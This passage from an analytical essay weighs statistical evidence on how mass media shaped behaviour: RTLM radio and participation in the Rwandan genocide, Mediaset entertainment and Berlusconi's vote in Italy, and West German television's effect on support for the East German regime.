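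His sample has 1,065 of the country's 1,513 villages, with an average of 389 people prosecuted in each. RTLM covered only 18.5% of the average village's area, so his map is consistent with Straus's claim that most of the country had poor reception.

Better coverage went with more participation. Moving from no coverage to full coverage raised the number of people prosecuted by an estimated 62% to 69%, depending on the adjustments made. Few villages had close to full coverage, so a more realistic comparison is a typical difference between villages, about 22 percentage points (one standard deviation). That difference raised total participation by 12% to 13%, militia violence by 13% to 14% and individual violence by 10% to 11%. These estimates are imprecise. With all adjustments included, the 95% confidence interval for full coverage runs from about 2% more participation to about 160% more, and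 the result for individual violence is significant only at the 10% level.

Prosecutions could mislead as a measure if radio coverage affected who was prosecuted. Where the killers were most thorough, fewer witnesses survived to accuse them, which would hide part of RTLM's effect. Radio might instead have encouraged survivors to come forward, but RTLM was off the air by then. Yanagizawa-Drott also used a household survey from 1999 and 2000, in which women reported how many of their children had died. More had died in villages with better RTLM coverage. This pattern appeared only among families who had lived in the village during the genocide. It mainly involved sons, which fits the killers' particular targeting of males.

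His placebo test with Radio Rwanda estimated an effect on total violence of almost exactly zero, but this result is not decisive because the margin of error was wide enough to include an effect nearly as large as RTLM's. The average village had 86% coverage from Radio Rwanda, which left few poorly covered places for comparison.

Some of the variation in RTLM's effect fits the idea that radio influenced people who were deciding whether to join in. RTLM had less effect on individual violence where Tutsi were a larger share of the population, perhaps because attacking them seemed riskier. Its effect on militia violence did not differ in this way. Militia violence hardly rose as coverage increased from a low level, then rose sharply once much of a village could hear the station. The estimates for each level of coverage are rough, but this pattern would make sense if militiamen were more willing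 to act when they knew that many others had heard the same message.

### Spillovers between villages

Militia violence was also higher in villages whose neighbours had good reception. Yanagizawa-Drott found that when the share of people within ten kilometres who could receive RTLM was 18 percentage points higher, militia participation in the village was about 48% higher. Reception in villages 10 to 20 kilometres away made no clear difference, and he found no clear effect of neighbours' reception on individual violence.

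He thinks that listeners who joined militias drew in people from nearby villages, or that news and beliefs spread by word of mouth. Perpetrators similarly told the journalist Jean Hatzfeld that militiamen came from neighbouring hills to lead the larger attacks and put heavy pressure on local men to take part. In 2021, Thorsten Rogall found further evidence of face-to-face mobilisation, according to a summary by the American Economic Association. Heavy rain made Rwanda's dirt roads hard to use, so fewer militiamen reached the wettest areas, and fewer civilians there took part in the killing.

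Some of the spillover may reflect how participants were counted. Gacaca courts tried people where the crime had happened rather than where they lived, so a militiaman who heard RTLM at home and killed someone in the next village would count as a participant there, even if he had recruited nobody.

The size of the spillover is also uncertain because nearby villages tend to have similar reception. A village's own coverage, terrain and commune together account for about 96% of the variation in its neighbours' coverage, so Yanagizawa-Drott had to estimate the spillover from the remaining 4%.

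### From villages to 51,000 people

No village comparison directly shows what would have happened if RTLM had never broadcast. Yanagizawa-Drott calculated it by using his estimates to remove the station from each village in turn. His equations relate coverage to the logarithm of the number of people prosecuted, so the number expected without RTLM is

N0 = N × e^(−b × r − s × n)

N is the actual number prosecuted, r is the share of the village with coverage, and n is the share of people within ten kilometres who have coverage. The estimated direct effect, b, is 0.418 for individual violence and 0.505 for militia violence. The spillover effect, s, is 2.04 for militia violence, and he sets it to zero for individual violence.

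For a village with average figures, the calculation works as follows:

1. The courts prosecuted 330 people for individual violence, and RTLM covered 18.5% of the village. Without RTLM the expected number is 330 × e^(−0.418 × 0.185), or about 305, so the station accounts for about 25 people.
2. They prosecuted 59 people for militia violence. Removing only the village's own coverage lowers this to about 54.
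3. Removing the neighbours' coverage as well, which averaged 18.7%, lowers it to about 37. The station accounts for about 22 militia participants, and about 17 of those come from the spillover.

Yanagizawa-Drott did this for every village in his sample, added up the village figures and scaled them to the whole country. He repeated the calculation 500 times, each time drawing the effects at random from the range his estimates allowed, and averaged the results. The national percentages are lower than those for the average village, partly because more of the violence took place where coverage was poor.

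| Kind of participation | People prosecuted | Attributed to RTLM | Share of that kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 432,600 | 28,300 | 6.5% |
| Militia, direct effect | 77,300 | 6,000 | 7.7% |
| Militia, spillovers | the same 77,300 | 16,500 | 21.3% |
| Total | 509,800 | 50,700 | 9.9% |

More than half of the total comes from individual violence, for which the evidence of any effect is weakest. Another third comes from the spillovers, without which the total would be about 34,000 people, or 7% of participants. He reports a standard deviation of about 21,000 for the total, which implies a range of roughly 9,000 to 93,000 people, or 2% to 18% of participants.

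The total also assumes that nothing would have replaced RTLM. Without it, the extremists might have made more use of Radio Rwanda or sent more organisers to the countryside. Yanagizawa-Drott also mentions a figure of about 50,000 deaths, but it assumes that deaths were proportional to prosecutions, which he calls speculative.

### Does reception measure listening?

In *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, Gordon Danning (2018), a researcher at a US free speech organisation, doubts that reception is a good guide to who heard RTLM. He notes that the median village had coverage over only a tenth of its area, and that a fifth of villages had none. But Rwandans also heard the radio in bars, taxis and markets, and people without a set went to a neighbour's house. Studies of rural Kenya and Zambia found that men carried radios to the fields, and most of Rwanda's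 farmland is on slopes, where reception is better than in the valleys. Li met people who remembered a militiaman who spent his mornings on the roof of his shop with a radio to his ear, then climbed down to tell others what he had heard.

This suggests that listening varied less from village to village than reception did. That is a good reason to distrust the size of Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate, though the error would normally make it too small. If coverage is 40 percentage points higher in one village than in the next, but people in both walk to places with a signal, listening might differ by only 10 points. Any extra violence in the first village then results from 10 points of extra listening, not 40. Many people in the second village are also listening, and the national calculation leaves out any effect on them.

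Measurement error could exaggerate the effect if the error was related to violence for some other reason. Danning suggests that terrain influenced whether families settled on hillsides or in valleys. If terrain also affected how easily attackers could reach them, coverage would partly measure how dangerous a location was. Yanagizawa-Drott's adjustments for terrain reduce this risk but can't remove it. Noisy data can also lead to overestimates, because only unusually large estimates are then statistically significant. A result that just passes the test is therefore more likely to be too large than too small.

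Measurement errors can also create a false spillover. If a village's own coverage is badly measured, its neighbours' coverage may help predict what people there could hear, and this will be counted as a spillover. Using the signal model's accuracy in a test against real measurements, Yanagizawa-Drott calculated that such errors would produce a false spillover coefficient of about 0.16, far below the 2.04 he found. But the test covered only errors in predicting the signal, not people walking to the next village to listen, which would also make the neighbours' coverage matter. If this were common, individual violence should show a spillover as well. He found no clear one, but his estimate is too imprecise to rule one out.

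Danning also tested whether RTLM coverage helps predict participation in villages not used to fit the statistical model. He randomly divided the villages into four groups, fitted Yanagizawa-Drott's model to three and used it to predict the fourth, and repeated this with 100 different divisions. The full model correctly predicted which of two villages had more participants 64.4% of the time, compared with 64.5% for the model without RTLM coverage. For militia violence, both versions scored 63.7%. For individual violence, including coverage raised the score from 63.5% to 64.1%, which could easily be chance.

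Danning takes this as a sign that coverage is a poor measure of listening or that listening had no effect. But a real effect can be too small to improve predictions. Yanagizawa-Drott's estimates imply that coverage explains only about half of one percent of the differences in participation that remain after his other adjustments. Adding coverage to the model would hardly change which of two villages it predicted to be more violent, even if he was exactly right about the effect. Similarly, smoking can cause a rare disease without helping much to predict who will get it. The test does show that a map of RTLM's signal would have been almost useless for finding the villages where the most people took part, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a "radio machete".

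### When violence began, and how many took part

Studies of larger areas have not found that RTLM increased participation. In *Subnational Determinants of Killing in Rwanda* (2017), the sociologist Hollie Nyseth Brehm compared 142 communes and found more killing in those near the centre of extremist power, those where the state met strong opposition, and those that were less cohesive. Danning reports that she also found no significant relation between RTLM coverage and the level of killing.

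That result contradicts Yanagizawa-Drott's less than it seems to. She measured deaths, using a government survey of victims, according to Science News, while he counted people prosecuted. His method also excludes differences between communes, which account for 72% of the variation in coverage. A comparison between communes could easily miss a modest effect, because killing was heavier in the south, where reception was worse. It should be more likely to detect the large militia spillovers, though, because most of them would stay within or near the same commune, and militias probably did much of the killing.

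The most direct challenge came ten years after Yanagizawa-Drott's article. In *How Radio Affects Violent Conflict*, Nyseth Nzitatira (formerly publishing as Nyseth Brehm), Billing and Edgerton (2024) used new data on RTLM's coverage and what they describe as more accurate measures of participation, and found no significant association between coverage and the level of participation. If random errors had been shrinking the earlier estimate, better data should have made the effect larger and clearer. The lack of a significant association therefore counts against the 10% figure, although it may still be compatible with a small effect.

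They did find that violence was more likely to begin immediately in areas that RTLM covered, and they suggest that the broadcasts helped create a critical mass of people prepared to start the killing. In 2014, Nyseth Brehm had reported a similar link between coverage and earlier violence. Their finding changes Straus's conclusion about timing, for which he had only hypothetical maps. It also fits the circumstances of the first days, when Radio Rwanda was giving little news and people needed to know who had taken power.

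Politics could account for part of this link. RTLM's main mast stood in the heartland of the regime, and Straus found that hardliners organised fastest where support for the dead president was strongest. *Predicting violence within genocides*, a study of all 145 communes, similarly attributes the late onset of violence to local opposition to the extremists and close ties between neighbours. In the commune of Maraba, which had poor RTLM reception, the killing began almost two weeks after the president's death and a day after his successor visited. Within four days, attackers had killed most of the Tutsi there.

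RTLM could have affected when people took part without affecting how many eventually did. Straus writes that hardliners eventually won control of every area the rebels had not captured, and then recruited on a large scale. RTLM may have helped them start sooner in some places, while visits, threats and local meetings brought the other places to a similar level of participation later.

### How far "10%" and "marginal but real" agree

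Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate and Straus's verdict are closer than they sound. If RTLM caused 10% of participation, the other 90% would have happened without it, and Straus was mainly disputing the belief that radio was the primary cause. About 15% of the perpetrators he asked said that radio had led them to take part. That figure is not directly comparable with the 10%, because some of those who said yes would have joined anyway, and some who said no were recruited by people whom RTLM had stirred up. But the survey does not rule out an effect as large as the one found by Yanagizawa-Drott, who cites Straus's interviews to explain the spillovers in his own results.

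Straus and Yanagizawa-Drott differ most over the militias. The 2019 edition of Straus's article still describes radio's effects as "conditional and marginal", while the village estimates attribute 29% of militia participation to RTLM. But about three-quarters of that 29% comes from spillovers, the least certain part of the calculation, and the direct effect alone is under 8%. The 2024 results on participation support Straus's view more than Yanagizawa-Drott's. The evidence now suggests that RTLM accounted for a tenth or less of participation, and there is better support for an effect on how soon the killing began.

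"Already willing" describes the people at the centre of the violence better than those they recruited. Many of Straus's respondents said they had joined because other Hutu threatened them, and RTLM added to the pressure by treating those who refused as accomplices of the enemy. But not everyone at the centre started out as an extremist. Li heard about an opposition activist who learned from RTLM to forget about parties and think only of ethnicity, and later led a local militia. Li doesn't think anybody can tell how much RTLM influenced him.

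## The case that entertainment shapes voters over years: Mediaset in Italy

Programmes with no political content could also influence voters, but more slowly than Nazi radio and RTLM, whose political messages had effects within weeks or months. On this view, years of quiz shows, soap operas and cartoons change what people know, how they spend their time and what kind of speaker appeals to them. A politician who suits these viewers may benefit long afterwards. Entertainment might even matter more than open propaganda, because people watch much more of it and see no reason to resist it.

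The best evidence comes from Italy, where Silvio Berlusconi built a national television network in the 1980s and entered politics only at the end of 1993. *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2019) found that people who had received his channels early were more likely to vote for his party, Forza Italia, when it first ran in 1994. The difference lasted for five elections.

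### From local stations to a national network

Italian law banned private television until 1976 and then allowed it only locally. Business groups got round the restriction by having formally independent local stations broadcast the same programmes at the same time. Berlusconi launched Canale 5 this way in 1980, and by 1984 he had bought two competing networks, Italia 1 and Rete 4. The Constitutional Court had already ruled such arrangements illegal, and in October 1984 judges in Turin, Rome and Pescara ordered the confiscation of his transmitters. Prime Minister Bettino Craxi, a political ally of Berlusconi, issued an emergency decree that kept the channels on the air.

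Until then the company that became Mediaset had built few masts of its own and mostly used those of the local stations it bought. Its coverage in 1985 therefore depended on where dozens of small broadcasters had happened to set up. The company had 1,710 transmitters that year, and about half the population could get a good signal. With the decree in place, Mediaset expanded to reach about 87% of Italians two years later and 98% by the end of 1990.

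Mediaset showed far more entertainment and far less news than RAI, the public broadcaster. For a 2018 version of their article, Durante and colleagues classified the television listings in the newspaper *Corriere della Sera* for one week of every month from 1983 to 1987. Mediaset filled 63% of its airtime with light entertainment and 27% with films, and showed almost no news or educational programmes. RAI devoted 34% of its airtime to news and 22% to education. A typical Mediaset channel showed about ten hours of entertainment a day, compared with three and a half on a RAI channel.

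Mediaset did not introduce newscasts until 1991, when nearly everyone could receive its channels. Places that got the signal early therefore had more years of Berlusconi's entertainment, but not of his news.

### Early signal and the vote for Forza Italia

In the 2017 draft of the article, Durante and colleagues used technical records for all 1,710 transmitters to calculate Mediaset's signal strength in 1985 at the centre of each of Italy's roughly 8,100 municipalities. Like Olken in Java, they adjusted for the signal each place would have had without hills in the way. They also adjusted for area, altitude, ruggedness, income, schooling and the size of the electorate. They compared municipalities only within the same electoral district and the same local labour market, an area defined by where people commute.

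A Mediaset signal one standard deviation stronger in 1985 raised Forza Italia's share of the 1994 vote by 0.85 percentage points. When Durante and colleagues paired neighbouring municipalities on either side of the threshold for good reception, the effect was between 0.58 and 0.83 points. They had no data on who watched Mediaset in the early 1980s, so these are the effects of being able to receive its channels rather than of watching them.

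The estimate compares places that got Mediaset early with places that got it a few years later, so it leaves out the effect of the years they had in common. To estimate the total, Durante and colleagues calculated that municipalities reached before 1985 had about seven years of access by 1990 and the others about four:

1. Three extra years went with 0.85 points, or about 0.28 points a year.
2. The average Italian had about five and a half years of access in the 1980s, and 5.5 × 0.28 is about 1.5 points.

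Forza Italia won 21% of the national vote in 1994, so 1.5 points is about one in every 14 of its votes. That estimate is only a rough guide because it rests on two assumptions. The first is that every year has the same effect. The second is that one standard deviation of signal is equal to three years of access, and there is no evidence that the two match.

A shift of this size can still matter under electoral rules that reward narrow wins. In 1994, three-quarters of the seats went to whoever came first in a district. Durante and colleagues estimate that without entertainment television, the centre-right would have won 18 fewer of these seats in 1994 and 61 fewer in 1996. These estimates assume that every vote it lost would have gone to its main rival.

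The effect did not fade between 1994 and 2008. The table shows the change in Forza Italia's vote for each standard deviation of signal in 1985, with a 95% confidence interval calculated from the published standard errors. The last two columns give the ages, in each election year, of people who were under ten in 1985 and of people who were then 55 or older.

| Election | Effect on Forza Italia (points) | 95% interval | Under ten in 1985 | 55 or older in 1985 |
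|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 0.85 | 0.4 to 1.3 | 18 or younger | 64 or older |
| 1996 | 0.71 | 0.3 to 1.1 | 20 or younger | 66 or older |
| 2001 | 0.83 | 0.3 to 1.4 | 25 or younger | 71 or older |
| 2006 | 0.95 | 0.4 to 1.5 | 30 or younger | 76 or older |
| 2008 | 1.02 | 0.4 to 1.7 | 32 or younger | 78 or older |
| 2013 | 0.20 | −0.3 to 0.7 | 37 or younger | 83 or older |

### Whether the early-signal towns already differed

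Mediaset's early coverage reached richer and more developed areas of Italy first. In a nationwide comparison, each standard deviation of signal strength went with 3.7 more percentage points for Forza Italia. When Durante and colleagues compared only places within the same small area, that difference shrank by about three-quarters. Even then, places with a stronger signal had incomes about 2.5% higher and slightly more educated residents. Adjusting for these differences hardly changed the estimate, but the places may also have differed in ways that nobody measured.

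Deliberate targeting seems unlikely. Berlusconi did not choose most of the sites, and neither his party nor the 1994 electoral system existed when the masts went up. The results also hold in municipalities of 1,000 people or fewer, which were too small for any broadcaster to target.

Durante and colleagues found no statistically significant relation between the 1985 signal and votes for the main parties in any election from 1976 to 1992, but these tests are too imprecise to detect a difference as small as the effect attributed to Mediaset. In 1976, four years before Canale 5 began, each standard deviation of 1985 signal strength was associated with 0.38 fewer percentage points for the Communists, give or take more than a point. In 1994, it was associated with 0.41 fewer points for the Democratic Party, which succeeded the Communists. The 1976 figure does not adjust for income and schooling,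 so the two aren't strictly comparable, and both could be due to chance. But towns with a stronger early signal may have been slightly less left-wing all along, which would account for some of Berlusconi's advantage there.

By the elections of 1987 and 1992, the early towns had already had several extra years of Mediaset, but in the main comparison they voted much like the others. If entertainment was changing voters, the change had little effect on how they voted until a party like Forza Italia was on the ballot.

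### Children and older viewers

To find out which voters were responding, Durante and colleagues used national election surveys of about 10,600 people between 1994 and 2013. They matched each person to the 1985 signal in the municipality where they lived. A signal one standard deviation stronger raised the chance of voting for Forza Italia by 2.9 percentage points on average. The effect was 7.8 points for people who had been under ten in 1985 and 9.8 points for those who had been 55 or older. It was not significant for people between those ages.

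Durante and colleagues point out that children and older people also watched the most television. In a 1983 survey, children under ten averaged 3.3 hours a day and people aged 55 and over about three, compared with 2.6 for those aged 25 to 44. But people aged 10 to 24 watched slightly more than the oldest group, and Mediaset had no clear effect on their votes. Viewing time alone cannot explain the age pattern, so Durante and colleagues propose a different mechanism for each group.

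They suggest that, for children, light entertainment replaced reading and social activities during the years when these matter most for development. Their evidence on skills comes from a 2012 OECD test of 4,598 Italian adults. Among people who had been under ten in 1985, each standard deviation increase in signal strength lowered numeracy by about a quarter of a standard deviation and literacy by about a fifth, though the literacy result is significant only at the 10% level. The same age group was 13 percentage points less likely to be interested in politics and ten percentage points less likely to belong to an association such as a union or a party. Older age groups showed no significant loss of skills or interest in politics.

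Conscription records for men born between 1973 and 1978 gave similar results, although the army's tests also measured personality. Durante and colleagues also cite a natural experiment in Norway, in which Øystein Hernæs and colleagues found that children exposed to entertainment television did worse on military entrance tests and got less education. The harm seems to depend on the type of programme, since Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro found signs that educational television helped children in the United States.

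The Italian effects on children are surprisingly large, given that children in late-signal towns usually got the same channels within five years. But the surveys record where people lived as adults, not where they grew up. If educated young people tended to leave certain kinds of town, the scores there would partly reflect who had left. The surveys also have too few respondents for comparisons within small areas, so the estimates compare people across whole provinces, which are several times larger than the electoral districts. In the municipal data, broad comparisons greatly exaggerated the effect. That may be why the survey estimate of 2.9 points is more than three times the municipal one, and the estimates for children could be exaggerated too.

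It is also unclear whether weaker skills explain the votes. College-educated respondents were only about two points less likely than others to vote for Forza Italia. A loss of a quarter of a standard deviation in test scores would have to affect voting much more than a college education does to produce a difference of 7.8 points. Lower civic engagement may explain some of the rest, but Durante and colleagues don't measure how much.

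The proposed explanation for older viewers is that they stayed loyal to the network. Among people who were 55 or older in 1985, each standard deviation of early signal raised the chance of getting their news mainly from Mediaset by 16.6 percentage points. Mediaset's newscasts favoured Berlusconi, so its entertainment had in effect built an audience for propaganda that came years later.

This mechanism is plausible, but the estimates are hard to reconcile. If the extra news viewing caused the whole 9.8-point rise in votes, 9.8/16.6, or about 60%, of the people who moved to Mediaset news must have changed their vote because of it. The comparable rate for Fox News was below 12%. Both Italian figures are imprecise, and loyal viewers who would have watched Mediaset news anyway probably watched more of it too. Still, either the estimated effect on older voters is too large or something besides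 the newscasts contributed to it.

### Simple language and the Five Star Movement

Forza Italia's advantage in the early-signal towns disappeared in 2013. That year the Five Star Movement, an anti-establishment party led by the comedian Beppe Grillo, ran in its first general election and won about a quarter of the vote. Each additional standard deviation of 1985 signal strength raised the movement's vote share by 0.52 percentage points. The movement was very critical of Berlusconi and, if anything, leaned left. Durante and colleagues conclude that Mediaset had made viewers receptive to populists in general, leaders who claim to speak for ordinary people against the political class.

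They think language is part of the explanation. They transcribed 38 appearances by 15 politicians on two talk shows, about 280,000 words, and compared how many of each politician's words came from a list of basic Italian vocabulary. Berlusconi used simpler words than his rivals in every election year they examined, with Grillo second in 2013. The American Economic Association's *Entertainment and the rise of populism* (2019) reports that survey data gave no sign that Mediaset viewers became more conservative. In an interview for that article, Durante says television's "language codes" made people more susceptible to a party that spoke simply.

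The transcripts are good evidence of how Berlusconi spoke, but they don't show that anyone voted for him because of it. Durante and colleagues also found that the parties that gained most from early exposure to Mediaset did worst in places with more educated residents and more voluntary associations. That pattern fits their account, though it covers only a handful of parties.

The case for a general taste for populism rests mainly on the 2013 result, whose 95% interval runs from almost zero to one point. The evidence on the Northern League, which scholars usually also class as populist, is less favourable. The League was one of Berlusconi's allies in 1994 and in most later elections, and early signal made almost no difference to his allies' combined vote in any of the six elections. An effect on the League could be hidden in that total, because it includes parties of quite different kinds,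 but nothing in the municipal results suggests one.

Durante and colleagues also considered whether viewers were grateful to Berlusconi or more familiar with him. More than 90% of Italians knew who he was in 1994, and early signal made no difference to that. It also had no clear effect on his overall rating, though early viewers expressed more trust in him on one of six questions about his personal qualities. The test for gratitude is weak. In a 1993 poll of 519 people, 13% named Berlusconi among those who had done most for Italy. The estimated effect of early signal was 7.5 percentage points, which is large relative to 13%, but with so small a sample it could easily be chance.

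### When the news changed, or viewers left it

*Partisan Control, Media Bias, and Viewer Responses* (Durante and Knight, 2012) tested whether loyalty to a network keeps an audience watching its propaganda when the news changes. After the 2001 election returned Berlusconi to power, his coalition gained control of RAI as well, and news on public television moved to the right. Right-leaning viewers then became more likely to watch the public channels, which were still to the left of Mediaset. Left-wing viewers switched from the main public channel to another that the left controlled before and after the election. This switching offset only part of the shift in the news that viewers saw.

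Viewers therefore do react to slant, which limits how much of its audience a broadcaster can keep through loyalty alone. But Durante and Knight studied the whole audience, and older people could remain attached even if many others switched.

Barone, D'Acunto and Narciso (2015), in *Telecracy*, studied what happened when people stopped watching the slanted news. Between 2008 and 2012 Italy replaced analogue television with digital, which added 78 free national channels to the existing seven. The government set each area's switching date mainly by the type of transmission equipment built in the 1950s. In Piedmont, which Jun and Lee later re-examined, the western provinces switched about six months before the regional election of March 2010 and the eastern ones about six months after.

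Barone and colleagues compared how the vote for Berlusconi's coalition had changed since 2005 on each side of the line. After adjusting for eastern households that had gone digital early, they estimate that the switch reduced the coalition's vote share by 5.5 to 7.5 percentage points, from a starting share of 52%. Its candidate won the region by less than half a point. The researchers found no such gap between west and east in earlier regional elections, or in the European election of June 2009, a few months before the switch.

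They also report that about 20% of the people who moved to digital television turned against the coalition. But their formula divides the loss by the share of voters who did not support the coalition, even though only its supporters could turn against it. Dividing by the supporters' share gives the 17% that Jun and Lee obtained.

Even the corrected rate is hard to reconcile with how many people changed channels. Across Italy, the new entertainment channels had about 11% of the early evening audience at the end of 2010. The share in western Piedmont was presumably higher, because everyone there had digital television. But even if a fifth of voters had stopped watching the old newscasts, about half of the Berlusconi supporters among them would have had to abandon him for the coalition to lose 5.5 points. The estimate could also be inflated, because only two of the region's eight provinces,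 Turin and Cuneo, switched to digital before the vote. Anything else that turned those two provinces against the coalition in the preceding months would look like an effect of television. Comparing Cuneo with the neighbouring region of Liguria gave a smaller drop of 2.5 to 4.7 points.

Most people who left the old newscasts did not switch to other news. The audience for digital news channels rose only from 0.2% to 0.8%, while the audience for entertainment grew tenfold. So Berlusconi's coalition lost votes as people watched more entertainment and less of his news. The losses were about two points larger in towns with many older people and in towns with the least education. Turnout also fell by about three points in places with many older voters, which suggests that some of his supporters stayed at home.

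### Content or loyalty

The digital switch suggests that much of Berlusconi's support among older viewers depended on a steady supply of favourable news. It does not refute the idea that entertainment shapes people over decades. Many of the programmes on the new channels had already appeared on Mediaset, and a few months of watching them would probably not reverse the effects of a childhood spent watching Mediaset.

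The ages in the table show that almost nobody who was under ten in 1985 could vote in March 1994, when Berlusconi first won. Weaker skills among Mediaset's child viewers therefore cannot explain why towns that received the signal early favoured Forza Italia that year. If the age pattern in the surveys is right, the difference came from people in their mid-sixties and older, who were also the most attached to the network's newscasts.

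Childhood exposure explains the later elections better than the earlier ones. The older group was dying out by 2008, yet the effect was at least as large as in 1994, which makes sense if the children of the 1980s were replacing older voters. Loyalty to Mediaset also doesn't explain the Five Star result well, because Grillo had no connection with the network and attacked its owner. The claim that entertainment itself made people more open to populists therefore depends mostly on the later elections and the test scores, where the estimates are less certain.

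Entertainment seems to have had a smaller but longer-lasting effect than slanted news. Durante and colleagues roughly estimate that exposure to it in the 1980s added 1.5 points in total, or about 7% of Forza Italia's vote in 1994. Barone and colleagues attribute 5.5 to 7.5 points to slanted news, which is 11% to 14% of the coalition's earlier share in Piedmont. Among older Italians, entertainment probably worked by leading them to watch the news.

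## The case that audiences use television for their own ends: West German television in East Germany

Many Italians stopped watching Berlusconi's newscasts as soon as something more entertaining was available. This fits the "uses and gratifications" approach in communication research, which gives audiences more control over how television affects them. People watch television to relax, follow football or find out what their own government won't tell them, and they take whatever serves that purpose. The programme-makers' politics may then have little effect, or an effect that nobody intended.

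The most surprising evidence that audiences use television for their own ends comes from East Germany. *Opium for the Masses* (Kern and Hainmueller, 2009) found that West German television seems to have made young East Germans more supportive of their communist government. The study was testing the common belief that Western broadcasts weakened such support. During the Cold War, the United States paid for stations such as Radio Free Europe because it expected uncensored news to erode support for communism, and after the Berlin Wall fell in November 1989, many political scientists gave West German television some of the credit.

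### How most East Germans escaped the state monopoly

The ruling Socialist Unity Party (SED) controlled East German television and had scripts checked before broadcast. West Germany had two main public channels, ARD and ZDF, and placed powerful transmitters along the border and in West Berlin so that East Germans could watch them. Kern and Hainmueller note that watching was never illegal, except for soldiers and police. In the early 1960s, though, party youth squads tore down hundreds of aerials pointing west, but the campaign was so unpopular that the authorities soon gave up. By 1984, 40% of households were connected to shared community antennas, which often carried Western channels.

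East Germans joked that ARD stood for *Außer Rügen und Dresden*, "except Rügen and Dresden", after the northeastern and southeastern corners that its signal did not reach. About a tenth of East Germans lived in these areas, according to *A Tear in the Iron Curtain* (Bursztyn and Cantoni, 2016). They owned as many television sets as other East Germans and, according to a study cited in *Media content's role in the making of a democrat* (Friehe, Müller and Neumeier, 2017), watched for about as long. The two groups therefore differed in what they watched.

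Around Dresden the East German state kept its monopoly on television, while elsewhere people could compare its programmes with Western ones or watch only the Western ones. Comparing the two areas shows what difference an outside rival made. It cannot show how much East German television persuaded people, because everyone could receive it.

### The survey of 1988 and 1989

Kern and Hainmueller used a confidential survey by the Central Institute for Youth Research, a state body that advised the East German authorities on youth policy. Between November 1988 and February 1989, when hardly anyone expected the government to fall, the institute questioned 3,564 people in eight of the country's 15 districts. Most were teenagers or young adults, and the average age was 23.

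In the Dresden district, 64% of respondents never watched Western television and 5% watched it daily, compared with 2% and 65% in the other seven districts.

Viewers and non-viewers expressed almost the same level of support for the regime. But seeing Western programmes in the Dresden district took some effort, and the people who did may have been unusually critical of the government. Kern and Hainmueller therefore used living in the Dresden district as an instrumental variable. They measured support with three statements, which respondents rated from 1 (fully disagree) to 4 (fully agree).

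| Statement | Effect of watching Western television |
|---|---|
| "I feel closely attached to East Germany" | +0.26 |
| "I am convinced of the Leninist/Marxist worldview" | +0.20 |
| "In East Germany, political power is exercised in ways consistent with my views" | +0.19 |

These estimates adjust for age, sex and parents' occupations. Without the adjustments, the effect on attachment is 0.22. That figure comes from dividing the gap in attachment between the Dresden district and the others (roughly 0.14 points) by the gap in the share of people who ever watched (about 66 percentage points).

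An effect of 0.2 to 0.26 is equivalent to one viewer in four or five moving up a single step, for example from "largely disagree" to "largely agree". Kern and Hainmueller describe it as an 11% to 15% increase in support, but that percentage depends on where the scale starts. If answers are numbered from 1 to 4, the increase is 7% to 9% of the average. Standard deviations are a clearer measure, and the effect was about a quarter to a third of one, which is moderate.

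### Escape or deterrence

Kern and Hainmueller considered two reasons why Western television might have helped the regime. The first is deterrence, because West German programmes showed unemployment, drug abuse and crime, and may have convinced viewers that capitalism was no better. The second is escapism, because East Germany had few restaurants, cinemas and clubs, and Western films and shows offered a few hours' relief from queues and indoctrination. The historian Stefan Wolle wrote that East Germans "collectively emigrated" to the West each night in front of their screens.

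The institute asked about a third of the respondents two questions that help distinguish between these explanations. Western television reduced attachment to West Germany by 0.17 points on a five-point scale, which could be due to chance. It raised satisfaction with leisure opportunities by 0.40 points, a much clearer result. Kern and Hainmueller conclude that escapism was the main reason. They describe viewers as more satisfied with life in East Germany, although this question covered only leisure.

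The leisure result is good evidence that people enjoyed Western television, but weaker evidence that enjoyment made them more loyal, because Kern and Hainmueller did not test whether it did. No part of East Germany received the entertainment without the news, so nobody can measure their effects separately. Kern and Hainmueller allow that the news may have reduced support for the regime while the entertainment more than offset that loss.

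### Exit visas and satellite dishes

People who applied to emigrate could lose their jobs or face prosecution, so the number of applications is in some ways a better measure of dissatisfaction than survey answers. Kern and Hainmueller compared 16 areas within the Dresden district, some of which had full or partial reception of Western television. Between 1985 and 1988, people filed an average of 6.0 new applications a year per 1,000 residents in areas without reception, and 2.8 in areas with at least partial reception. In all four years, the rate in areas with partial reception was between the rates in areas with full reception and areas with none.

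Factors other than reception clearly mattered too. In 1988 the Dresden district had the highest rate of the eight, 16.4 per 1,000, but among the districts with good reception the rate varied from 2.4 in Schwerin to 11.8 in East Berlin. The highest rates were in districts with big cities. The comparison within the Dresden district does not adjust for differences between city and countryside, which could explain part of the gap.

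Kern and Hainmueller also found that some officials had noticed the calming effect. In the town of Weissenberg, residents had illegally installed a satellite dish to get Western channels. When the postal authorities ordered them to remove it, the mayor and local party officials objected, writing that people had become "much more content" and had withdrawn all their applications to leave. The officials wanted to keep the dish, so they had a reason to exaggerate, but the national leadership acted on such reports and lifted almost all restrictions on private dishes in August 1988.

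The archives also suggest that some of the dissatisfaction around Dresden may have been resentment at being left out. People there knew what the rest of the country was watching and complained about missing it. If so, lacking Western television annoyed them more than having it contented other East Germans, and the effect would have been smaller had nobody in East Germany been able to watch. Either way, people wanted access to the programmes for their own reasons.

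### Dresden's peculiarities and the respondents' candour

The survey result is valid only if the Dresden district was like the others in everything except television. Kern and Hainmueller compared 24 characteristics, including housing, pollution, crime and divorce, and found nothing unusual about Dresden. The SED's share of the vote there in 1946, before television, was also close to average. Housing was scarce, so people could not easily move to get a better signal, and East Germans moved to another county about once in a lifetime.

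People in a dictatorship may also be afraid to answer honestly. The institute handed out unmarked questionnaires to groups, such as a lecture class, and collected them in a sealed urn. Many respondents did criticise the system, and 35% disagreed with the statement about Marxism-Leninism. Caution would distort the comparison only if people around Dresden were more or less candid than people elsewhere.

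Kern and Hainmueller compared Dresden separately with each of the seven other districts and got similar results, so one unusual district among the seven is unlikely to have produced the effect. Something unusual about Dresden could still explain it, because all seven comparisons use the same Dresden respondents.

A better check uses Greifswald, a town in the northeast that also mostly lacked Western television. In a 1984 survey, people with access to Western television again expressed more support for the regime than people in Greifswald did. Only 167 respondents lived there, but the town is at the other end of the country from Dresden, so Dresden's peculiarities cannot explain the result.

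### No detectable effect on the protests of 1989

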